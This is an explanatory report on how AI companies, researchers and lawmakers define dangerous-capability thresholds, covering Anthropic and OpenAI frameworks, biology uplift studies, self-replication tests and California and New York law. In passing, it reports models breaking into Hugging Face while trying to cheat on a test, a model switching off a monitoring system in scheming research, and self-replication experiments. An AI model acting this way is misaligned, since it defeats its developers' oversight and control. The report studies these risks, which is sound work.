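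In its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to a news item on the trading platform Webull. It said it had become less confident in this answer because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models. In September, Anthropic again judged a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, to be well below its human researchers and engineers.

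### The threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic also reworded its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, to make it "better track the threat model of concern". Before then, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help capable groups, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, make and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. The harm now need only be comparable to COVID-19, which makes the threshold easier to reach. But the model must also be able to stand in for scarce world-leading experts, rather than just help significantly, which makes the threshold harder to reach.

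About two weeks later, Anthropic assessed another model, Mythos 5. It judged the model to be below the new threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic also said that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is close to the kind of help the old wording described. But the old wording required much greater harm, so it might still have excluded the model. The published statements therefore don't show whether the change in wording affected the verdict.

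### OpenAI's Critical level and Astra

OpenAI kept its wording for cybersecurity while a model approached the threshold. Under its April 2025 framework, a model reaches the Critical level if it can do either of two things without a person guiding it:

1. Find unknown flaws in many "hardened", or well-protected, critical systems and develop working ways to exploit them, at every level of severity.
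2. Plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's earlier models had reached only High. The assessment was preliminary, and OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

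OpenAI nevertheless began acting as if the model might meet the definition. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and monitored all use of the model with tools. It estimated that this monitoring added about 20% to the computing power the monitored activity needed. OpenAI also stopped one form of training on its newest models for two weeks, partly because of the break-in at Hugging Face.

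On 1 September OpenAI decided that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws. Because it might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 newer flaws, and Astra did much better than its predecessor. Specialists then tested it on a well-protected browser and operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. These results fit the first condition, although OpenAI still had to judge that they justified the word "many".

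### Ambiguity, vagueness and missing evidence

People can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold because the wording is ambiguous, because it is vague, or because they lack evidence. More testing directly helps only with the lack of evidence.

The phrase "compress two years of progress into one" had more than one meaning, so readers of a survey showing a fourfold productivity gain could have disagreed about whether the model met the definition. The company could fix this by choosing one meaning.

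A word is vague if it has one meaning but no precise boundary. A company network with current software, strong passwords and constant monitoring is clearly hardened, and one with none of these clearly isn't. If someone removed the protections one at a time, there would be no exact point at which the network stopped being hardened. "Many", "dramatic" and "entry-level" are vague in the same way.

Even a vague word like "hardened" can settle clear cases. Outside testers found in April that Claude Mythos Preview could carry out an attack from start to finish on small company networks with weak security. That result alone wouldn't meet OpenAI's second condition, because those networks clearly weren't hardened.

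Drafters can make a definition less vague by setting a threshold. Anthropic did this when it wrote that an AI system replaces its researchers at "competitive costs" if the cost is within a factor of five. The choice of five is somewhat arbitrary, but a fixed threshold lets different people reach the same verdict.

A disagreement about whether a model meets a definition can come from missing evidence or from the definition's wording. The wording is the problem if people who knew everything about the model would still disagree. Otherwise, evidence is missing, as when Anthropic said in April that it couldn't yet observe how much Mythos Preview would contribute to later models. More evidence on that question would come with time.

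Unclear wording also weakens the evidence. Anthropic suspected that fewer of the 18 employees it surveyed would have rated Mythos Preview so highly after discussing what the question meant. If so, some of them had a different idea of what replacing an entry-level researcher involves. A larger survey with the same question would have had the same problem.

### "Cannot rule out" and inductive risk

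When the evidence is incomplete, a company can mistakenly treat a dangerous model as safe, or treat a safe model as dangerous and needlessly delay it, add security and block requests. How much evidence the company should require depends partly on which mistake is worse. Philosophers of science call this problem inductive risk.

A simple calculation shows how it works. Let *p* be the probability that the model is past the threshold, *M* the harm from missing a dangerous model, and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Precautions are worth taking if

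*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as *p* > *F* / (*M* + *F*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the company should act when *p* is above 50%. If missing a dangerous model is 19 times as bad as the other mistake, it should act when *p* is above 5%. Two companies could therefore agree on the evidence and on what the definition means, but act differently because they weigh the mistakes differently.

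By acting once it "could not rule out" the Critical level, OpenAI treated a missed danger as a worse mistake than a false alarm. It started many of its precautions 25 days before it reached a verdict. The verdict was positive, but neither outcome would have proved whether acting early was right, because OpenAI had to decide with the evidence available on 7 August. Hardly anything can be ruled out completely, and the phrase doesn't specify a threshold, so someone has to decide whether a 1% or a 10% chance is low enough.

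Anthropic built the same preference into its first tests. In 2023 it counted a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries. It also set the tests to trigger before a model became dangerous, aiming for a buffer equivalent to a sixfold increase in effective compute. In 2024 it dropped the fixed buffer because the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large one should be. But it would still act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show otherwise.

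Under the 2026 policy, in force since February, a model crosses the research threshold if Anthropic *determines* that the condition is met. If the company thought there was a 30% chance that a model had crossed, the 2024 rule would probably have required the stronger precautions, since the company couldn't show that the model was below the threshold. Under the 2026 wording, it could reasonably say that it had made no such determination. The new policy does require regular Risk Reports, which also discuss dangers below the threshold, but this change in default could still affect more decisions than any of the revisions to what "acceleration" means.

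### Do companies move thresholds to suit themselves?

A critic can point out that Anthropic dropped the entry-level researcher standard two weeks after saying it was hard to rule out, and that the July revision also made the research threshold harder to reach. Companies have a strong incentive to make such changes, since crossing a threshold can mean expensive security and delayed releases. Zvi Mowshowitz predicts in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on the company's August report, that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He would prefer companies to honour their thresholds even then, since a commitment is worth little if it applies only when the company agrees with the result.

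The argument for revising a definition at this stage is that drafters can't foresee every problem and discover some only when they have a real model. In 2023 Anthropic included a model's early ability to copy itself among the triggers for stronger protections. It later concluded that this ability, at the level it had described, did not require them. Keeping a threshold that nobody believes in diverts effort from more serious risks and may teach staff to treat the policy as a formality. GovAI took a similar view of the February rewrite, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. It also worried that other developers would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

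The individual changes support different verdicts:

| Change | Effect on the threshold |
|---|---|
| February 2026: entry-level researcher removed | Harder to reach |
| April 2026: rate of progress, not productivity | Harder to reach on one reading, unchanged on the other |
| May 2026: novel weapons | Easier to reach in the harm required, harder in the help required |
| July 2026: comparison with the fastest past rate | Harder to reach |

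The charge is weakest for April. The new wording kept Mythos Preview below the threshold, but it matched the arithmetic Anthropic had published a year earlier. The February and July changes did more than clarify. Removing the entry-level researcher threshold took away a warning level that models were approaching, and Anthropic noted in the new policy that it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds. Anthropic gave a reason for the July change that outsiders can examine and dispute.

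OpenAI's handling of Astra is evidence against the strongest form of the charge. In August the company was already planning to revise its framework, and it could have changed the definition of Critical before applying it. Instead it used the existing wording, announced that the model had crossed the threshold and delayed parts of its development. A sceptic could answer that a company has less reason to move a threshold if crossing it doesn't stop a release, and that OpenAI then decided its safeguards were good enough and released the model within weeks.

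Mowshowitz also expects developers to act when a model is obviously risky but technically below a threshold. Anthropic, for example, restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners because of the model's hacking ability, even though the company's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks. Such decisions make the precise wording of a threshold somewhat less important, but outsiders then have to rely on the company's judgement without a published rule to check it against.

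Companies could assess the next model under both the old and new wording and publish both verdicts, which would make honest corrections easier to distinguish from convenient ones. The change would be hard to attack as self-serving if the verdicts matched. Otherwise, the company would have to explain why the new wording was better. For Mythos 5, this comparison would have shown whether the May rewording kept the model below the threshold for novel weapons.

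## How rival definitions produce different tests

A company that rewords a threshold can assess one model under both wordings and compare the results. Comparison is harder when separate research groups start from different definitions, because each group also chooses its own tasks, participants and scoring. Between early 2025 and early 2026, researchers reported three results about AI and biology. A model outscored 94% of expert virologists on laboratory troubleshooting. Using models raised novices' odds of writing a workable laboratory plan almost fivefold. Access to models made no significant difference to whether novices could finish a sequence of laboratory tasks. These results need not conflict, because troubleshooting, planning and carrying out laboratory work are different abilities.

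### Construct validity and its main kinds

A construct is an abstract attribute, such as reasoning ability, that testers can measure only through indicators. Construct validity is how well a test measures the construct its makers say it measures. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) contrasts constructs with criteria, which testers can observe directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular textbook. A model's score on a set of virology questions is good evidence of how it would do on similar questions, but much weaker evidence that it could help someone grow a virus, because that also depends on skills, people and equipment that the questions don't cover.

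Content validity is how fully a test covers what it is meant to measure. A test that asked only about choosing an agent, the first of OpenAI's five stages in making a biological weapon, would have poor content validity as a test of the whole process, however hard its questions were.

A test has criterion validity if its scores agree with a measure that people already trust. A quick automated hacking quiz has it if models that do well on the quiz also do well when specialists watch them attack a realistic practice network. When the trusted measure comes later, researchers call this predictive validity, which Salaudeen and colleagues treat as a form of criterion validity. A test of written laboratory plans has predictive validity if people who write better plans later have more success in the laboratory. For dangerous capabilities, the ideal outcome to compare scores with would be real attacks,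 so testers have to rely on substitutes.

Consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on test scores. If a regulator judged models by a multiple-choice virology test, a developer could lower its model's score by removing knowledge of virology. That would make the model less useful to vaccine researchers and might do little to stop an attacker who mainly needs practical advice.

The term "construct validity" itself has rival definitions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses it as the overarching idea, with other kinds of validity as evidence for it. Salaudeen and colleagues list it as one of five kinds, alongside content, criterion and consequential validity, and external validity (whether results hold in other settings).

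Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat validity as a feature of the conclusion that someone draws from a score, rather than of the test alone. They write the reasoning as

M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A is a set of assumptions, and I is the inference. The measurement and the assumptions together imply the inference. Suppose M is the finding that novices with a model write better laboratory plans. To infer that more novices could produce a virus, a reader also has to assume that novices can follow a good plan and get the materials. The same score can therefore support a modest claim and fail to support an ambitious one.

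### How often benchmark authors define their target

Bean and colleagues wrote the review of 445 language-model benchmarks that Branford and Kraft cite. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, and a keyword search reduced these to 2,189. An AI model screened out papers that didn't fit the criteria, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts then read these, kept 445 and answered a set of questions about each one, including how its authors defined their target, chose their tasks and justified their conclusions.

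About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring. Of those definitions, 47.8% were contested, meaning that the word has many possible definitions or no clear one, as with "harmlessness". About 37% of all the benchmarks therefore used a contested definition. Another 22% had no definition, so roughly 59% had either a contested definition or none.

The 59% overstates how many authors were careless, because the contested group includes any author who precisely defined a disputed word, as Wallach and colleagues recommend. The 22% with no definition are a clearer failure. Other findings point to weaknesses in the steps after definition. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

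The review is limited evidence about dangerous capabilities because it covers conference papers and so misses tests that companies develop and run privately. Its reviewers' judgements also varied. When two of them assessed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. However, Bean and colleagues cite one set of tests by Phuong and colleagues as an example of how a clear definition can guide the choice of tasks.

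### Four definitions of help with biology

Most developers' frameworks include some version of the risk that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Researchers have defined this risk in terms of at least four capabilities, each with its own kind of test.

| If the capability is... | ...then the tester | Who or what succeeds or fails |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Gives the model multiple-choice questions | The model |
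| Troubleshooting skill | Asks the model what went wrong in an experiment | The model |
| Helping a novice plan | Compares plans by novices with and without a model | A person with a model |
| Helping a novice at the bench | Compares laboratory work by novices with and without a model | A person with a model |

In 2024, Li and colleagues published an early and influential test of knowledge, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). It consists of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Such tests are cheap, quick and easy to repeat. But a model can sometimes recognise a correct answer it wouldn't have produced unaided, and with four options it will get about a quarter of the questions right by guessing.

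A model's knowledge is also a poor predictor of what a user could get out of it. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a dangerous capability as a model's ability to advance an attacker along a path to misuse. The attacker can send messages to the model but can't alter it. The paper scored twelve commercial models on hazardous knowledge, resistance to repeated attempts to get round the safeguards, and how usable the harmful content was when a model complied. The rank correlations between the scores were only 0.33 to 0.56, so ranking the models by knowledge would often give the wrong order for the other two.

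Under Jin and colleagues' definition, a model that refuses well is less dangerous, whereas Harding and Sharadin would discard its refusals. The two groups can reach opposite verdicts on the same model without either being mistaken, because only Jin and colleagues judge the model together with its safeguards.

The main test of troubleshooting is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues introduced in 2025. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In each question, the test-taker sees four to ten statements and has to pick out all the correct ones, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). Someone who guessed true or false for each statement would get all four right one time in 16, and all ten right about one time in 1,000,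 so luck matters much less than in a four-option test. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and help from colleagues.

The result shows that o3 could give good advice about a problem an expert had described. A novice might not know which details to mention, or notice that anything had gone wrong. The test measures the quality of the advice, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds for novices concern what people can do with it.

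The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied whether models help novices write plans. In *Long-Form Tasks*, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink present the institute's method as an alternative to sets of short questions. Testers ask for a complete protocol, meaning step-by-step instructions for an experiment. On the ten-point feasibility scale in UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a protocol that scores below five lacks at least one essential component. The institute has also checked selected protocols in a laboratory.

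In a UK AISI study, novices wrote protocols for recovering a virus using either frontier models or only the internet. Those who used the models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Even the low end of that range is a large effect on planning. CSIS points out, though, that the study did not test whether people could produce a virus.

### Why 4.7 times the odds is not 4.7 times as likely

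Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that models make non-experts "almost five times more likely" to write a feasible protocol. That isn't what an odds ratio means. If *p* is the probability of success, the odds are

odds = *p* / (1 − *p*)

A person who succeeds one time in four has a probability of 25% but odds of 1 to 3, or about 0.33. An odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's. The same odds ratio of 4.7 gives very different increases in probability, depending on how many people succeed without the model:

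| Success with the internet alone | Success with a model | Ratio of the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.5 |
| 5% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

The odds ratio is close to the ratio of success rates when success is rare, but much larger when success is common. If more than about 21% of the internet group had written feasible protocols, the other group could not have been "almost five times more likely" to do so, because its success rate would have to exceed 100%. If a definition counts any doubling of the success rate as dangerous, an odds ratio of 4.7 meets it only when fewer than about 36% of people succeed without the model.

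Zhang and colleagues give a similar figure in their study of novices who answered biology questions on a computer. They describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate than novices without them, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high. The two numbers are close here because few novices without models answered correctly.

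### From the page to the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could do the laboratory work themselves. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions at a laboratory in Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the assignment. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

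The tasks followed the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with a virus that researchers commonly use to carry genes into cells. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to find the right materials in an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

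Four of the 77 people with access to models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models reducing the completion rate by about three-quarters, having no effect, or more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. In both cases, the rate with models is a little more than double the rate without them, which is still inside the interval. The trial therefore doesn't support the idea that these models greatly helped novices finish the sequence, but it can't rule out a doubling either. The researchers estimate that, with so few successes, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a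 doubling of the odds.

"Success at the bench" turned out to have several meanings within this one trial:

- **Growing cells.** 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, which narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant.
- **Partial progress.** Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models completed 21 of them.
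- **A typical task.** When the researchers combined all five tasks in the trial, they estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

The researchers also lowered the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure. They did this after the trial but before they knew who had been in which group, so they couldn't have picked a number to favour one result.

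Their records suggest some reasons why high benchmark scores didn't carry over. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the assembly task, and novices may not have known enough to catch the errors. Two-fifths of the people with models never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to learn by watching.

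### Why the results do not contradict one another

In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Hong and colleagues used many of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the choice of model can't explain much of the difference between the two studies' results. Zhang's novices had to select or write answers, while Hong's had to keep cells alive for weeks.

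The models on their own often outscored the novices who were using them. A tester who defines the capability as the model's own skill will therefore often get a higher score than one who defines it as what a novice achieves with the model. A more experienced user might do better than either the model alone or a novice using it, but neither study of novices can show this.

A model can greatly improve novices' planning without a visible effect in the laboratory. Suppose 40% of novices can write a feasible protocol with the internet alone, and a model raises that to 76%, an odds ratio of 4.7. Suppose also that only one in ten people with a feasible protocol can carry it out, with or without a model. The share who finish then rises from 4% to 7.6%. With 75 people in each group, researchers would expect three successes without the model and about six with it. Chance could easily produce that difference,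 so a trial of this size would probably miss the near doubling in success.

The results would conflict if someone used one as a substitute for another. Anyone who concludes from o3's score on virology questions that novices can now make viruses is predicting what would happen in a laboratory, and Hong and colleagues' trial is evidence against that prediction. The trial does not, however, show that models give no useful help with biology.

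Even the laboratory trial leaves out part of the path to harm. Participants didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of completing one project from start to finish. Other design choices also change what a trial measures. In a smaller trial, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), volunteers tried to get bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin, with or without OpenAI's o1 model. An expert helped anyone who got stuck, so that everyone would complete as much as possible. This is a good way to find out where people struggle, but it can't show how many would have finished alone.

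There may also be a factual disagreement. UK AISI says that in its internal laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between heavier use and success at growing cells. The difference may come from the tasks, or from who chose to use the models most, since keen participants might both ask more questions and work harder. Researchers could investigate by randomly assigning people to use a model a little or a lot.

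The same kind of trial is spreading to other fields. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a study for UK AISI in which 157 participants attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. The researchers were interested in attackers below expert level. A hacking test can resemble the real activity more closely than a biology test can, because the test and real hacking both take place on computers. Less inference should therefore be needed to get from the score to the claim it is used to support.

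### Self-replication

Disagreement over definitions also affects tests of the model alone. In December 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai released *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They counted a trial as a success if an AI system created a live, separate copy of itself without human help. Systems built on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 did so in 50% and 90% of trials, respectively. The researchers had told the systems to replicate and had given them software tools, and the copies ran on the same computer as the originals.

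UK AISI uses a more demanding idea of replication in RepliBench, a set of tests it published in 2025. RepliBench covers four abilities a model would need to spread across the internet: obtaining its own parameters, obtaining computing power, copying itself onto the new computers, and staying there. The tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models had succeeded more than 60% of the time.

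UK AISI nevertheless concluded that models were unlikely to replicate under real conditions. They did best at getting money and computing power and struggled with the later stages. An average success rate across stages also doesn't show how often a model would complete all of them. A model with a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages would complete all four about 13% of the time. With chances of 90%, 90%, 40% and 20%, the average would still be 60%, but the model would complete all four only about 6% of the time.

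Pan and colleagues' result is compatible with this, because a model can be able to copy files and start a program on its own machine without being able to rent another one under a false identity. The two groups mostly disagree about which of these abilities counts as "self-replication", and so about whether models have crossed a red line. For someone worried about an escaped model, the definition that includes obtaining another machine seems more useful, since a copy on the same computer stops running when the computer's owner switches it off.

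UK AISI's definition of self-replication doesn't quite match its test, RepliBench. Its report defines self-replication as models making new copies of themselves "without being explicitly prompted to do so", which makes it partly a matter of propensity. RepliBench gives models tasks to complete, so it measures some of the abilities they would need but not whether they would use them unprompted. The institute separately reports no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Pan and colleagues' systems didn't self-replicate under this definition, because the researchers had told them to.

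These results cover models released up to October 2025, and newer ones may do much better. The models that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 showed some skills that a model could use to replicate itself. But they were trying to cheat on a test, so the incident is at most indirect evidence about replication.

Claims about how well researchers have covered this danger also depend on definitions. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, none of which addressed self-replication. If regulators rely on question sets, that is a serious gap in content validity. But RepliBench consists of tasks rather than questions, so counting questions can make a field look less studied than it is.

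Summerfield and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, make a related complaint about research on "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers don't share. They compare it to 1970s research on whether apes could learn language, which they argue relied heavily on anecdotes, attributed human traits too readily and lacked a clear theory. They argue that people who study scheming risk the same mistakes without an agreed account of what counts as scheming. One reply is that a field can make progress before it agrees on a definition. Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), gave a working definition and reported specific acts, such as a model switching off a monitoring system, which a developer has reason to worry about whatever anyone calls it. Researchers can show that a behaviour is possible without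 agreeing on a definition. Agreement matters more for claims about how common scheming is or whether it is increasing, because researchers who count different acts will get different totals.

### What a benchmark author should state

Bean and colleagues' checklist for benchmark authors begins with a precise definition, its scope, and anything it leaves out. If the target has several parts, they recommend measuring each one separately. Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend that researchers define the conclusion they want to draw, list the conditions it depends on, look for evidence for and against each condition, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. For a dangerous capability, an author who combined this advice would state:

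1. what the model, or the person using it, has to do, in enough detail for an outsider to mark an attempt as a success or a failure
2. which parts of the path to harm the test omits
3. what the comparison group had, and the success rates of both groups as well as any ratio
4. the broadest claim that the author thinks the score supports, and the assumptions that connect the two
5. what result would have led the author to the opposite conclusion

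With that information, readers can work out what they disagree about. Suppose two readers accept every number in Hong and colleagues' trial. One thinks the models gave novices no uplift, because no more of them finished the core tasks. The other thinks the models did give uplift, because novices who used them got further. They disagree about whether "uplift" includes partial progress, and a second trial wouldn't settle that.

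Now suppose both readers define uplift as at least a doubling in the share of novices who finish, but only one believes the models reached that level. The interval of 0.24 to 2.62 is wide enough for either to be right, and a larger trial with the same models and tasks could show which one is.

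## How definitions become fixed in law and shared standards

A law can make people use the same definition even if they never agree on whether "uplift" includes partial progress. California, New York and the European Union have each adopted a legal definition of severe AI risks. Developers, scientists and governments have also sought agreement without legislation, through shared lists of risks, common testing methods and, since November 2026, a proposed limit on AI capability.

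### Four ways a definition can settle

A definition has stabilised when people stop disputing it in practice. This can happen in at least four ways, each of which leaves a different issue unresolved.

| How the definition settles | What people share | What they may still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on words | A sentence | Which models fit it |
| Agreement on cases | A verdict on particular models or events | The general rule behind the verdict |
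| A shared test | A procedure and its scores | What the scores mean |
| A decision by an authority | A duty to use one definition | Whether it is the right one |

OpenAI and Anthropic both refer to people with basic technical backgrounds, but they could disagree about who has one. People who agree that the models that broke into Hugging Face did something dangerous can still disagree about whether the worrying capability was hacking or escaping control. Two laboratories can run the same virology questions, and one may treat the score as a measure of textbook knowledge while the other treats it as a measure of danger. In California, a company has to use the figure of 50 deaths even if it thinks that number is wrong.

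*The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), by Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, uses the bicycle as its main example of how disputes end. A dispute reaches what they call closure when the groups involved come to see the problem as solved, whether or not evidence solved it. The makers of early air-filled tyres offered them as a cure for vibration. Racing cyclists didn't mind vibration and saw no need for the tyres until riders who used them began to win races. The racers then accepted the tyres as the answer to a different problem, how to go faster. If definitions of dangerous capabilities follow this pattern, rival definitions will gradually disappear, and which one remains will depend partly on which groups had a say and what they needed it for.

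Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer studied a zoology museum in Berkeley in *Institutional Ecology, "Translations" and Boundary Objects* (1989). Trappers, amateur collectors, administrators and biologists wanted different things from the museum, but they could work together by using the same maps, specimens and standard forms. Star and Griesemer call these shared things boundary objects. A boundary object is loose enough for each group to use in its own way and stable enough for everyone to recognise. On this account, rival definitions of a shared term will persist because the term's looseness lets people cooperate. Problems should appear when somebody needs a single definition that binds every group.

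New laws in California and New York set how much harm counts as catastrophic, but they let each company define the capabilities that could cause it.

### California's definition

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and has been in force since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text. A "catastrophic risk" is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to one of two results:

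- death or serious injury for more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The harm must also come from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of the following:

- provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
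- evades the control of its developer or user

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires both the harm and the conduct, but the Future of Privacy Forum's explanation of the law, *California's SB 53*, lists them as alternatives. Under that reading, a model that briefly evaded its user's control would be a catastrophic risk even if nobody could have been hurt.

The law also sets a baseline by excluding risks from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model trained on broad data. A developer can therefore cite a textbook that contains its model's answer, but not a rival's chatbot that gives the same one. This keeps each new model from becoming part of the baseline for the next.

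Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill in 2024 and convened a group of experts, whose recommendations SB 53 was meant to implement. The wording of SB 53 changed considerably in the two months before the legislature passed it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, describes a version in which "dangerous capability" was a separate legal term.

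| | Bill in July 2025 | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| "Dangerous capability" | A separately defined term | No separate definition |
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Events that count together | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | The model conducts or assists one | The model carries one out without meaningful human oversight |
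| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, and serious or violent felonies, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion and theft, without meaningful human oversight |

In its September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed several changes that narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns. These included merging "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk", dropping independent audits, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The lower casualty figure, however, broadened the definition to include smaller disasters.

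The change for cyberattacks may matter most. Suppose a criminal gang directs a model at every step of an attack that causes $2 billion in damage. The July wording counted assisting a cyberattack as a dangerous capability, so the risk of such an attack could have qualified as catastrophic. The enacted wording excludes that risk because people were supervising the model. A developer could therefore follow the law's definition exactly and leave out one of the most familiar ways criminals might misuse its models.

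SB 53 requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework explaining how it defines and assesses its own thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law doesn't set a capability threshold itself, so two companies can comply with very different ones, as one would expect from the boundary-object account.

### How New York came to use the same words

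The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025), defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a large developer's model caused or "materially enabled". The harm had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that, with no meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

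The bill also set conditions for cases where another person inflicted the harm. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor, the person's conduct had to be a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer had to have been reasonably able to prevent or reduce the harm. These conditions mattered because the bill prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

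Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that she opened negotiations with a text almost identical to California's law. She also reportedly threatened to veto the bill if legislators refused a complete replacement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). Hochul and the legislators settled on a compromise that used much of California's text but kept some of New York's provisions, such as a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents.

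Governor Hochul signed New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and its amendments on 27 March 2026. The amended act repeals the earlier article and adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the figures of more than 50 people and more than $1 billion. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster's comparison, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, confirms that both states define catastrophic risk the same way.

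New York's lawmakers lowered their threshold from 100 people to 50 mainly because California had already chosen 50, and nobody had to show that 50 was the better number. Companies benefit from having one definition to follow in both states. But because New York copied California, the match is weak evidence that the definition is right.

Researchers have since begun using the figures too. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote a study of possible AI-enabled terrorism, told the Harvard Gazette in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that his group defined a major event by the same 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion because AI laws use those figures. As more people adopt a number for this reason, it becomes harder to change, even if few of them would defend it.

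### The European Union's four risks

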